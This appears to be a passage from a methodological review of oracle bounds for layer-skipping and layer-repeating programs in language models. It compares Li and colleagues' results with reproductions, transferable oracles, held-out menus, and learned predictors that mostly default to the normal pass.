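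| Model | Level | Default | Skip only | Repeat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Easiest | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| | Hardest | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Easiest | 37.2 | 42.7 | 57.3 | 74.7 |
| | Hardest | 10.3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Easiest | 26.9 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| | Hardest | 1.3 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Easiest | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
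| | Hardest | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

Qwen2.5-3B has the largest headroom on every level. Its score rises from 26.9% to 87.8% on the easiest questions and from almost nothing to 41.8% on the hardest. But its default score depends heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues report a default of 17.7% on a smaller set of test questions from the easiest level. Westerhoff and colleagues raised it to 58.2%, on what they take to be the same questions, by adding one trivial worked example (what is 1 + 1?) to the prompt while keeping every layer in its normal place. Much of this model's headroom on easy questions is therefore available without changing the layers.

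Repeating layers beat skipping them for every model and level, and allowing both did much better than either alone. On the easiest level, skipping alone added 7.6 points to LLaMA-3.2-3B's default score and repeating alone added 17.3. Even if the two searches had corrected entirely different questions, together they would have solved 62.6%. The combined search solved 85.0%, so at least 22 points must come from programs that the separate searches did not find. Many questions may need a mixture of skipping and repeating. Alternatively, mixed edits may simply produce a greater variety of answers, which raises an oracle bound whether or not the mixture does anything useful.

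Li and colleagues again report that many questions have a successful program shorter than the default pass. In the 2026 study, a shorter program worked for 71.9% of the questions the default pass got right, but for only 34.0% of those it got wrong and the search corrected. Most corrections therefore came only from programs at least as long as the default, so overthinking cannot be a general explanation of why models get these questions wrong. In the 2025 study, the correcting programs had been the shorter ones. The reason for the change is unclear, because the two studies used different models and questions and the 2026 paper doesn't report its length penalty.

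The share of solvable questions that required repeating or skipping layers rose with difficulty in three of the four models. LLaMA-3.2-3B was the exception, which Li and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the dataset's difficulty levels and which questions are hard for this model. They also report that the share of questions with at least one successful program rises steadily as the search allows more repetition. This is nearly guaranteed, because adding programs can never lower an oracle bound.

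Li and colleagues describe the successful programs as simple. Of the segments in these programs, 57.7% consist of a single layer and over two thirds of at most two consecutive layers. Most segments run no more than twice. They interpret this as a limitation of pretrained models, whose training favours local reuse of layers over more elaborate programs.

### Trying every route

An oracle bound from a tree search depends partly on how many trials the search runs, which edits it allows and how strongly it favours short programs. In *Block-Level Recursion*, Sakalyan, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this by allowing so few programs that they can try them all. Each program repeats one contiguous block of layers once and leaves the other layers in order.

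In a model with L layers, a block that starts at the first layer can end at any of L layers, one that starts at the second can end at any of L − 1, and so on. The total is L(L + 1)/2, or 300 programs for a model with 24 layers and 666 for one with 36. This total grows with the square of the depth, whereas the number of programs with arbitrary skips and repeats grows exponentially.

Sakalyan and colleagues tested six model families on ten reasoning benchmarks. The best block varied by model, task and question. Using the answer key to choose the block raised scores by 59.1% on average and by up to 75.8% on individual tasks. They conclude that this small family of programs keeps most of the potential of the larger ones.

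The abstract reports the gains as plain percentages, which could be relative or in percentage points. For a model with a default score of 40%, the average gain of 59.1% would mean an oracle bound of 64% if it is relative and 99% if it is in points. Percentage points seem more likely. On a task where the default score is 10%, an oracle with hundreds of programs to choose from should easily double the score, so a maximum relative gain of 75.8% across ten benchmarks would be surprisingly small. If the average gain is in points, the average default score can't have been higher than 40.9%. But the unit is inferred from the size of the numbers, so any comparison of the average gain with Li and colleagues' results should treat it as uncertain.

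Because the testing is exhaustive, the bound can't be attributed to a lucky seed or a generous number of trials, but chance can still inflate it. Each question gets 300 tries, compared with 200 in Chain-of-Layers, and that is more than enough to saturate the score on a multiple-choice benchmark by chance. The independence null is easy to calculate because every question is tested with the same programs.

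### The missing comparison with ordinary samples

A user who can run a model 200 times on one question could instead leave the layers alone and draw 200 random samples. An oracle that picked the best of these would also score far above the default pass. The layer programs would show more than the benefit of repeated tries only if they scored higher than the same number of samples.

Neither of Li and colleagues' papers makes this comparison. The 2025 paper compares its 200 trials only with a single default pass. The 2026 paper doesn't state how many trials it used, though Westerhoff and colleagues found 100 per question in the released code. Its comparison with random sampling uses at most five samples, which raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's average score across the five levels of DART-Math from 32.8% to 43.8%.

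Westerhoff and colleagues likewise compared five ordinary samples per question with a search of 200 trials. For Qwen3-8B on their easiest level, one sample solved 48.8% of the test questions and five solved 54.0%, while the search found a program for 88.5% of a larger set of questions from the same level. The sampling score was still rising by about one point with each extra sample, so we can't tell from these numbers what it would be after 200. The gap might close slowly or hardly at all, since a model nearly certain of a wrong answer will repeat it in almost every sample, whereas changing the layers can change the answer.

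With an equal number of tries, the evidence still favours the programs, but by less. Westerhoff and colleagues took the five programs that had solved the most questions in one set and ran them on another. At least one of the five was right on 43% of the new questions on average, against 37% for five random samples. This six-point lead is consistent with layer edits producing more varied answers than random sampling does, but it is much smaller than the 30 to 60 points of headroom that comparing many programs with one default pass suggests.

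### What an independent reproduction confirmed

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the search on the four models from the 2026 paper and on two more, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. They wrote their own version from the published descriptions, before Li and colleagues released theirs. It ran 200 trials per question on 10,000 questions, 2,000 for each of five levels. The prompt included the worked example. They ran every search three times with different random seeds.

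The bounds were high again. On the easiest level, the search found a correct program for 68.7% (LLaMA-3.2-3B) to 97.1% (Qwen3-32B) of the questions. On the hardest, the range was 43.5% to 60.2%. Qwen2.5-3B, whose default score had depended so much on the prompt, went from 32.8% to 82.3% on the easiest level and from 8.2% to 43.5% on the hardest, so it still had headroom with a better prompt. The bounds hardly changed between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. This shows that the total is repeatable, though the individual corrections may not be.

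Scores for individual levels are not directly comparable between this study and Li and colleagues', because the levels are different. Westerhoff and colleagues mixed competition problems with grade-school word problems and sorted them by how often another model failed them, so their easiest level is 92% grade-school problems and their hardest is 95% competition problems. LLaMA-3.2-3B is worse at the grade-school problems, and its default score is higher on the hardest level (24.4%) than on the easiest (18.8%).

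Westerhoff and colleagues then checked the four findings of the 2026 search one by one. The first was that skipping and repeating layers together beats either alone, and that repeating alone beats skipping alone. This held for every model and level. The advantage of repeating over skipping is less secure, because when they used Li and colleagues' released search, it held on average over the three seeds, but one seed reversed it on all three Qwen models they tested.

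The finding that most solved questions have a shorter successful program held for five of the six models, with shares between 50.5% and 91% depending on the level. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the share was 39% to 45%. These searches used the 2025 paper's length penalty of 5, which favors short programs, so they are not an independent test of how common such programs are.

Harder questions also needed repetition more often in five of the six models. In Qwen3-32B, the shortest successful programs for easy questions mostly skipped layers in a few places, while those for hard questions repeated layers throughout the model. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, again the exception, the share of solvable questions that needed repetition fell as difficulty rose, mostly because the easier levels contained more of the grade-school problems it handles badly. On competition problems alone, the share stayed about flat.

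The fourth finding, that successful programs consist of very short segments, depends on the search used. With their own search, Westerhoff and colleagues found that only 21% to 38% of the edited segments covered a single layer in five of the models, compared with the 57.7% that Li and colleagues report. When they ran the released search on a reconstruction of Li and colleagues' questions, the share rose to between 70% and 81%, probably because that search lets only the first edit to the default program cover several layers and limits every later edit to one. If so, the short segments result from the search's rules and are weak evidence of how pretrained models reuse their layers. The claim that most segments repeat at most once had more support, holding in the shortest successful program for 74% to 86% of solved questions.

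The two searches also explore very different programs. The released version uses almost its whole budget on programs that share the same first edit. On the easiest level with Qwen3-8B, it evaluated one program with a single edit per question, while Westerhoff and colleagues' version evaluated about 29. The deepest program it tried for a question typically combined nine edits, compared with three in theirs. The released version also tries the same programs repeatedly because it starts every question from the same seed. On that level, one program was correct for 60.7% of the questions. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave each question its own seed, the most frequent successful program covered only 0.9% of them, but the oracle bound barely changed. A different list of edits would usually have supplied another successful program, so a question does not necessarily need the particular program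 that the search found for it.

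## Repeating the measurement on fresh samples and held-out questions

An oracle bound counts a program as a success after a single correct output, which may be a fluke. An experimenter can check by rerunning the successful programs on the same questions or by running the same list of programs on new questions. Štefánik and colleagues call the ordinary oracle bound a "hindsight" oracle and warn that, over many programs, it is a "multiple-comparisons trap". In statistics, "multiple comparisons" refers to the problem that, with enough comparisons, some will look good by chance.

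### New option orders on ARC-AGI

Štefánik and colleagues base the warning on their own search on ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the model must choose which of four grids the rule would produce from a new one. They stored six orderings of the four options for every puzzle, three for selecting programs and three for checking the results. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 81 of 262 puzzles in its default pass.

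The search ran 150 trials per puzzle and found an apparently valid program for 82 of the 181 puzzles that the default pass got wrong. Only 38 of those puzzles still had a valid program under the held-out orderings. Of the 333 programs that passed the search, 119 picked the right grid in all three held-out orderings. The oracle bound, which also counts the puzzles that the default pass solved, falls from 62% to 45%, and the headroom falls from 31 points to about 15.

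Far more programs passed the second test than guessing would explain. Random guessing would pass 1.6% of the time, so about five of the 333 valid programs would have passed by chance, but 119 did. Štefánik and colleagues also re-scored 524 programs that the search had rejected, and 7 of them (1.3%) passed.

But new orderings don't expose guesses based on what a grid contains. A search over many programs can find a preference that happens to fit a given puzzle, such as choosing the grid with the most blue cells. A harder check would run the same program on a new grid that follows the same rule.

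### The transferable oracle

Štefánik and colleagues repeated the measurement on MMLU, the four-option exam, by sampling new answers. They used 20 test questions from each of 49 subjects. For each subject, a search picked the ten programs that did best on ten separate worked examples. With the default pass, this gives eleven configurations per question. The answer key to the test questions is used only when the oracle chooses among these configurations.

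The experimenters sampled an answer from the model's probabilities under each configuration, then sampled again with a new random seed. The hindsight oracle counts a question as solved if any of the eleven configurations was right in the first sample, while the transferable oracle counts it only if at least one configuration was right both times. Štefánik and colleagues call the difference between the two scores "luck".

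They applied this test to OLMo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, two open models whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved during training). Pre-training produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer in the expected way. The table gives percentage scores for some checkpoints, with the independence null for the hindsight oracle in the last column.

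| Checkpoint | Default pass | Hindsight oracle | Transferable oracle | Independence null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 25% of main pre-training | 39.2 | 80.3 | 60.0 | 93.6 |
| OLMo-3, base model | 53.3 | 86.6 | 76.8 | 98.6 |
| OLMo-3, after post-training | 60.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 97.4 |
| SmolLM3, 5% of main pre-training | 25.2 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 75.4 |
| SmolLM3, base model | 20.4 | 58.2 | 36.6 | 70.1 |
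| SmolLM3, first stage of post-training | 48.4 | 65.2 | 54.8 | 81.0 |
| SmolLM3, after post-training | 54.9 | 76.5 | 66.1 | 91.3 |

Before post-training, luck accounts for 16 to 26 points of the hindsight score, except in the OLMo-3 base model, where it accounts for 10. After post-training, it accounts for 4 to 10. The remaining headroom is 18 to 24 points for OLMo-3 and 6 to 19 for SmolLM3. A quarter of the way through OLMo-3's main pre-training, about half of the 41 points of hindsight headroom remain on a second draw of samples.

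The smaller share of luck after post-training is partly a result of the test. The median confidence of OLMo-3's default answers rises from about 60% during most of pre-training to at least 97% after post-training. A model that confident gives nearly the same answer every time, so it will pass a second draw whether it knew the answer or merely happened to prefer the right option. The 18 points that survive in the final OLMo-3 model are therefore less well tested than the 21 points that survive at the earlier checkpoint. (Post-training also makes it harder to select the better program, which is a separate effect.)

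### How much luck survives two draws

Štefánik and colleagues describe the transferable oracle as a conservative floor because it penalises a good program that sometimes fails. A program that is right 70% of the time passes both draws only 49% of the time. This argument works for a single program, but when there are many, each has a chance of passing both draws by luck, so the oracle may not be a floor.

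If configuration j answers a question correctly with probability p_j, and all draws are independent, it passes both draws with probability p_j². The chance that at least one of K configurations does so is

1 − (1 − p_1²)(1 − p_2²) … (1 − p_K²).

The table applies this formula to two invented cases. The last column gives the highest average score a selector could reach. Every configuration is equally good on every question, so this score equals the accuracy of a single configuration.

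| Configurations | Hindsight oracle | Transferable oracle | Best possible selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, each with a 50% chance on every question | 97% | 76% | 50% |
| Eleven, each guessing among four options | 96% | 51% | 25% |

The second draw removes much of the luck in both cases, but the transferable oracle still scores far higher than any selector could, so its score can be too high as well as too low. An experimenter could avoid the overestimate by choosing one successful configuration per question after the first draw and scoring only that one on the second. In the two invented cases, this would give 50% and 25%. For OLMo-3 and SmolLM3, a third draw would show how many of the programs that passed twice were reliable.

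After 5% of its main pre-training, SmolLM3 scores 25.2% on its default pass, about what guessing would give, and 37.0% with its transferable oracle. The higher score does not require any hidden knowledge, because eleven independent guessers would reach 51%. The model may still have learned a few answers that its default pass does not produce.

### Below the independence null

The hindsight oracle falls below the independence null at every checkpoint, by 11 to 15 points for OLMo-3 and 12 to 20 for SmolLM3. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the programs' successes overlap heavily with one another and with those of the default pass, and that the programs add no complementary coverage beyond chance.

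This result weakens the case for complementary strengths but does not rule them out. Differences in difficulty between questions also pull a bound below the null, which could hide some real complementarity. A score below the null also does not mean that all the headroom is luck, since part of it remains in the second draw.

The null also helps explain why OLMo-3's headroom shrinks during training. Between the earliest checkpoint and the final model, the hindsight headroom falls from 43 points to 23, and the distance from the default score to the null falls by almost the same amount, from 57 points to 37. The early model had more wrong answers that a program could correct by chance, so its larger headroom is not evidence that it had more unused ability.

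### Mistakes that repeat

A second draw removes only the luck that comes from sampling. A program that makes the model always choose option B will be right on the same questions in both draws, because only the random seed has changed. The four constant configurations described earlier would therefore keep their perfect score on the transferable oracle. Westerhoff and colleagues did find programs on MMLU-Pro that answer with the same letter almost every time.

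Even an ordinary test score can hide this problem. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that its prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, listed the correct answer first in all 500 selected questions. With worked examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100% on 238 of these questions. It always took its most likely token, so running it again would have produced the same perfect score.

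When Manik and Wang shuffled the options, the model scored 0.6% on the 500 questions. Position cannot fully explain this low score, because a model that always answered A would still have scored 23.8%. They had also changed the prompt and the code that extracts the answer, and in other tests the model often failed to give its final answer in the required form. Even so, the perfect score provides no evidence about whether the model recognises misconceptions.

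Answer format can also create headroom that remains when the measurement is repeated. SmolLM3's base model scores 20.4% on MMLU, lower than its earlier checkpoints, and Štefánik and colleagues attribute the low score to answers in the wrong form. A program that corrected the form would succeed on both the original and fresh samples without improving the model's reasoning.

### Choosing on half the samples and scoring on the rest

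With many samples per question, an experimenter can use some to choose the configuration and the rest to score it. This is the cross-fitting described earlier, applied to each question separately. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, did this for an oracle that chooses the number of samples and leaves the model's layers in their normal order.

Bahuguna tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and drew at least 64 answers per question, with written reasoning. A majority vote over N of these samples returns the most common answer. For each question, the oracle uses the answer key to choose the N that gives the most accurate vote on average, from powers of two between 1 and 64.

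The best N depends mainly on whether the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples will almost always be wrong, while a single sample will be right 30% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote will almost always be right. In Bahuguna's data, voting over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Most of the oracle's gain comes from using the answer key to determine when to rely on the vote.

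With one sample per question, Qwen scores 34.2% and Llama 27.3%. The oracle raises these scores to 48.6% and 44.0%, a headroom of about 14 and 17 points. To see how much of this headroom depends on choosing N and scoring the choice with the same samples, Bahuguna randomly split each question's samples into two sets of 32, chose N on one set and scored that choice on the other, then repeated the process for a total of 500 random splits. N was limited to 32.

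Under this limit, the oracle's score fell from 46.1% to 43.9% for Qwen and from 40.7% to 38.1% for Llama. The check could not include votes over all 64 samples, because no samples were left to score them on. The scores for those votes are probably inflated the most, because 64 samples allow only one vote of 64, which is either right or wrong, whereas the score for a smaller N averages over many possible votes. Another check, which allowed votes over all of a smaller set of 32 samples, put the overstatement at 4.3 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama.

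Bahuguna therefore estimates the real headroom at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Before running the analysis, Bahuguna had committed to revise the published figures only if the drop exceeded a margin of about five points. The drop did not exceed it. Bahuguna later called this rule weak. The margin mostly reflected differences between questions, which cancel out when the two oracle scores come from the same questions.

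This oracle loses a much smaller share of its headroom than the layer-program oracles did before post-training. Luck affects its score less because it chooses among only seven configurations, and most of their scores are averages over many votes.

However, headroom can be reliable without reflecting hidden knowledge. A model's most common answer to a question is usually the same in both halves of the samples, so a good choice of N in one half tends to remain good in the other. Even if that answer is a habitual guess, the answer key still shows whether it happens to be right. This is a particular concern for Llama, whose score with one sample is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

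### A fixed menu on new questions

Westerhoff and colleagues tested a list of layer programs on questions that were not used to choose it. For each of their six models and five difficulty levels, they ranked every program, including the default pass, by how many of 1,500 mathematics questions it had solved during the search. They then ran the highest-ranked programs, which they call a menu, on 500 test questions from the same level.

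The table gives average scores across all models and levels. The averages for the single fixed program and the full search are calculated from the separate results for each model and level. The search covers all 2,000 questions in a level, including the test questions.

| Method | Questions with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| Default pass | 28% |
| One fixed program | 28% |
| Five ordinary samples | 37% |
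| Menu of 5 programs | 43% |
| Menu of 100 programs | 71% |
| Separate search of 200 trials per question | 73% |

The menu of 100 programs solves almost as many new questions as a search for a separate program for each question. When Westerhoff and colleagues ranked the programs on all 2,000 questions, including those they then used to score the menu, the menu solved 72%, so its score depends very little on which questions are used for ranking. The result also supports the earlier conclusion that a search mainly supplies a varied list of programs, since tailoring the list to each question adds hardly anything.

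Only the menu's total score generalises, though, not the choice of a program from it. For every test question, the oracle still uses the answer key to decide whether any of the hundred answers is right.

Testing a single fixed program shows how much of the gain depends on that choice. Westerhoff and colleagues took the 20 non-default programs that succeeded most often on the training questions and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. It scores 28% on average, the same as the default pass. Much of the fixed program's average is due to its effect on Qwen3-32B, whose answers often run past the 50-token limit. The program gets that model to answer sooner, which raises its score by up to 17 points. For the other five models, the fixed program averages slightly less than the default pass.

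Programs that are no better than the default pass can still be useful together if they succeed on different questions. Westerhoff and colleagues report that, except in Qwen3-32B, no single edit solves clearly more questions than the default pass, but each helps with a different set. On the second-easiest level, 24 of Qwen3-8B's top 25 programs are edited, and each of these changes one block of layers. The blocks are spread across many parts of the model but mostly avoid the layers around 6 and 25, where the model's tolerance for editing changes.

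These differences could come from complementary strengths or from the ordinary variety of answers that different layer programs produce. The menu of five beats five ordinary samples for every model and level, which fits either explanation. To find out whether the ranking matters, Westerhoff and colleagues could run a hundred randomly chosen programs that leave the model working. If those also solved about 71% of the questions, the ranking would have helped only by avoiding programs that break the model.

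### One choice for a whole subject or benchmark

An experimenter can also limit the oracle's use of the answer key by making it choose less often. Štefánik and colleagues tested one selected program for each subject in MMLU. Across seven post-trained models, the selected programs scored 63.7% on average, compared with 66.0% for the default pass and 69.2% for chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

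An oracle that chose among the three configurations separately for each question scored 81.6%, 12 points higher than always using chain-of-thought. When it had to use the same configuration for all the questions in a subject, it scored 74.2%, and its advantage fell to 5 points. Each choice among three configurations conveys at most 1.6 bits, so over 980 questions the question-by-question oracle can use at most about 1,550 bits of information from the answer key. The subject-by-subject oracle makes only 49 choices, so it can use at most about 78 bits.

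If written reasoning helps with some physics questions and hurts with others, an oracle that must choose once for the whole subject will miss the benefit of choosing for each question, so its lower score does not prove that the rest of the headroom was luck. But this oracle's choice is closer to one that a user could make, since a user often knows the subject of a question and can test the three configurations on other questions from that subject.

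Even the 5-point advantage may be inflated, because the oracle's configurations were chosen and scored on the same 20 questions per subject. At 70% accuracy, a score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points. If the three configurations were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear, on average, 8 or 9 points better than it was. The effect is probably smaller than this, because the configurations answer the same questions with the same model, so their errors are probably not independent. But noise alone could still plausibly produce a 5-point advantage. Choosing a configuration on ten questions per subject and scoring it on the other ten would test this.

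Manik and Wang tested an even coarser choice, made once per benchmark. They ran seven open models with three prompting methods each, for a total of 21 configurations, on four benchmarks. They combined the four accuracies into a weighted average that gives most weight to mathematics. The best single configuration scored 0.776, and choosing the best one for each benchmark raised this to 0.796. With larger samples for three of the benchmarks, the scores were 0.765 and 0.787.

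The headroom is only about two points, even though this oracle can switch between different models and between ways of running one. In the smaller sample, all of it comes from two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, the best configuration for that benchmark beat the one that was best overall by 2.5 points. On the shuffled version of TruthfulQA, the difference was 9.6 points, but that benchmark makes up only a tenth of the average. With 238 questions per benchmark, the GSM8K difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score, so part of this small headroom may also come from picking the highest of 21 noisy results.

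## Choosing a configuration without the answer

If a selector recovers part of the headroom, that part was available without the answer key. Recovering nothing is inconclusive, because a better selector might still succeed. Even so, trying to reach the bound with a selector is the closest thing to a direct test of whether anyone could use the extra right answers.

Researchers have tried two main ways of choosing a layer program without knowing the answer. They either train a small network on the results of searches, or try candidate programs on worked examples and compare how confident the model is in the resulting answers.

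### Learning from searched programs

Li and colleagues built their 2026 predictor to replace the search with a single guess. A separate, frozen embedding model converts the question into vectors. A small trainable network with about 2.1 million parameters then predicts, for every layer of the main model, whether a new segment starts there and whether to skip that segment, run it once or run it twice. Each segment can cover at most four layers. A beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial combinations at each step, ranks complete programs by their predicted probability, and the main model runs the top-ranked one. Choosing the program this way adds about 0.8% to the computation of a default pass.

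The network learns to imitate the successful programs that the tree search found and gets no examples of failure. In the released code, which Westerhoff and colleagues examined, every successful program becomes a training example, up to 50 per question. The recommended settings reduce the weight of the default pass to 0.3 when a shorter program also solves the question. The network gets no information from inside the main model, so it has to predict from the question alone which rearrangement of that model's layers will help.

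For LLaMA-3.2-3B on the easiest level of DART-Math, Li and colleagues report that the predictor raises accuracy from 48.9% to 54.6%. The 48.9% comes from a single random sample, whereas the predictor's programs choose the most likely token at every step. The default pass scores 51.1% when it does the same, so changing the layers adds 3.5 points, or five questions out of 141. Over the other four levels, the gain ranges from 0.8 to 2.8 points. Across all five levels, the predictor adds 35 correct answers on 1,651 test questions.

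The other models gained more. Averaged over the five levels, the predictor added 5.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.0 for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and 13.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. We can't calculate what share of the oracle headroom these gains recover, because the paper reports its oracle bounds on a different set of questions. LLaMA-3.2-3B's default score on the easiest level was 37.7% on that set, compared with 51.1% on the set used to test the predictor. Still, a gain of two or three points is small next to the headroom on the oracle set, which was 32 to 47 points.

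Li and colleagues also report that with LLaMA-3.2-3B, five predicted programs outperform five random samples, averaging 51.2% versus 43.8%, but both pass@5 scores are oracle bounds.

### Gains on other subjects

A predictor trained only on mathematics also appeared to help with unrelated subjects. LLaMA-3.2-3B's unweighted average over 13 MMLU-Pro subjects rose from 25.6% to 44.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the predictor learned general strategies for controlling computation.

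Another method in the same comparison makes this explanation doubtful. MindSkip, a router that can only skip parts of the model and is designed to save computation, averages 44.7% on the same subjects. But it scores 14.2% on the easiest mathematics level, compared with 51.1% for the default pass, and 9.0% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 78.4%. Even ShortGPT, which permanently removes some layers, beats the default pass on MMLU-Pro, averaging 32.1%. A model that can barely do arithmetic after losing layers is unlikely to have become much better at physics and law. More likely, something unrelated to knowledge, perhaps the form of the answers, lowered the default score, and various changes to the layers removed that obstacle.

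Westerhoff and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, so the model didn't have to write an answer. With this scoring, LLaMA-3.2-3B got 31.5% both by default and with the predictor. The predictor lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B by about two points each.

### The reproduction

Westerhoff and colleagues trained the same predictor on the results of their own searches, using the prompt with the worked example. They tested six models on five difficulty levels, with three search runs for each combination. In all 90 cases, the predictor ranked the default pass first on every test question, so it recovered none of the headroom the searches had found, which averaged 45 points. The released training code gave the same result on their data.

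They then tested the predictor under the original conditions, using Li and colleagues' released search, their prompt and a reconstruction of their questions. As before, they chose the fixed program on separate validation questions. The table shows results for the easiest level. The first column of scores gives the default pass in per cent, and the other two give the change in percentage points over three search runs.

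| Model and prompt | Default pass | Predictor | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original prompt | 0.9 | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, worked example | 54.2 | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.7 to −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original prompt | 42.8 | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, worked example | 65.8 | −15.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, original prompt | 38.2 | −18.9 to −5.5 | −1.6 to +0.4 |
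| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, worked example | 43.5 | −31.9 to −3.0 | −6.5 to −3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, original prompt | 38.8 | −2.7 to −0.5 | −9.2 to −6.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, worked example | 41.6 | −4.6 to −0.9 | −10.1 to −5.7 |

The predictor helped only with the original prompt, and only for the two models that often fail to give a usable answer to it. Qwen3-8B tends to copy the placeholder word from the instructions, and Qwen2.5-3B usually runs out of tokens before it answers. All their gains came from questions where the default pass gave no usable answer. When the prompt included the worked example, neither the predictor nor the fixed program produced a meaningful gain for any model at any level.

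Wherever the predictor gained, the fixed program gained more. This comparison is the relevant one for the claim that different questions need different programs, because a selector that uses each question to choose a program should do at least as well as one program used for all of them. The predictor did much worse. For Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest level, it added at most 7 points, while the fixed program added at least 34.

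The predictor's gain also varied with the random seeds. On the second-easiest level, its gain for Qwen2.5-3B ranged from 0.7 to 13.5 points when Westerhoff and colleagues changed the seed of the search, and from 7.1 to 13.5 points when they changed only the seed for training the predictor.

The predictor did better on ASDiv when Westerhoff and colleagues used a chat template, the markup that labels each speaker's turns. The predictor raised Qwen3-8B's score from 47.9% to 66.6%, whereas their fixed program lowered it to 43.3%. But the default pass scores 70.6% without the template, so the predictor only recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding it. The predictor also chose the same program, one extra pass through layer 17, for over 90% of the questions, so it had in effect found a better fixed program.

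### What the reproduction leaves unexplained

For two of the four models in the original study, the worked example alone beats the published predictor on all five difficulty levels. On the easiest level, Westerhoff and colleagues measured the default score of 58.2% mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-3B with the worked example, compared with the predictor's published 46.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures are 73.8% and 61.0%.

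Repairing format failures doesn't account for the average gains of 2.3 and 7.0 points that Li and colleagues report for LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, because these models rarely fail on format. Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce those gains and say they cannot explain them. With the original prompt, their predictor changed LLaMA-3.2-3B's score by between −4.7 and +0.1 points, and it lowered Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B's score in every run and on every level.

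The default scores also differ. With the chat template that the released evaluation code applies to the Qwen models, Westerhoff and colleagues measured 9.9% for Qwen3-8B's default pass on the easiest level, where the paper reports 57.4%. The reproduction evidently still differs from the original conditions in some unknown way. Such a difference, or luck, could explain LLaMA-3.2-3B's small published gain. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B's average gain of 7 points is harder to explain this way, and it is the best remaining evidence that the predictor did more than repair answers.

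### Why the predictor chooses the default pass

According to Westerhoff and colleagues, the predictor always chooses the default pass because the network represents a program as a separate decision for each layer. Most successful programs change only a few layers, so "keep" is the right label for 80% to 90% of the individual decisions. The default pass's own frequency can't explain the choice, since it makes up only 2% to 7% of the training programs.

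Suppose a model has ten layers and the search finds ten successful programs, each skipping a different layer. Every layer appears in nine of the ten programs. If nothing in the question indicates which program will work, the best prediction for each layer is to keep it. Together, these predictions give the default pass, even though it isn't one of the ten programs.

The same explanation fits the predictor's behaviour under the original conditions. Because the released search mostly tries programs with the same first edit on every question, that edit dominates the training labels, and for three of the four models the predictor mostly switches between it and the default pass. To check this, Westerhoff and colleagues swapped the two searches for Qwen3-8B. The predictor no longer settled on the default pass for their questions when they used the released search, but it did settle on the default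 pass for the original questions when they used their own search.

They also tried to push the predictor away from the default pass. The table shows three of these attempts for Qwen3-8B on 500 of the easiest questions.

| Change to the predictor | Questions given another program | Answers corrected | Answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 48.2% |
| Start new segments much more readily | 32.4% | 10 | 13 | 47.6% |
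| Penalise keeping layers | 36.2% | 6 | 43 | 40.8% |
| Weight rare operations by inverse frequency | 62.2% | 4 | 102 | 28.6% |

In each case, the predictor changed the layers more often but was no better at picking the questions where this helped. If it had learned something useful about individual questions and merely changed the layers too rarely, at least one of these adjustments should have corrected more answers than it made wrong.

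The predictor's lower-ranked choices are more useful. Averaged over all six models, at least one of its top five programs was right for 40% of the test questions, compared with 37% for five random samples. But the fixed menu of five programs described earlier, which is the same for every question, reached 43% on the same test questions. The predictor's lists are also close to a fixed menu, since for any one model and level, its top-five lists for all 500 test questions contain only 6 to 24 different programs in total.

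Štefánik and colleagues obtained the same result independently. When they trained the predictor on 490 MMLU questions, it learned to leave the layers unchanged, and the average score over seven models was 66.0%, the same as the default pass. A predictor trained on mathematics did slightly worse than the default pass on MMLU.

### A selector for multiple-choice questions

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a predictor directly on MMLU-Pro, using 7,845 questions for training and 2,800 for testing. It again ranked the default pass first for every test question, so Qwen3-8B scored 43.9%.

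When the answer key was used to pick from the predictor's top five programs, the score rose to 62.5%, compared with an average of 45.3% for five programs drawn at random. But when Westerhoff and colleagues retrained the predictor five times from different starting weights, it arrived at the same five programs every time and proposed them for every question, even though its lead over random selection had suggested that it had learned something. One program was the default pass, and the other four skipped layers 20–23, 24–27, 28–31 and 32–35 respectively.

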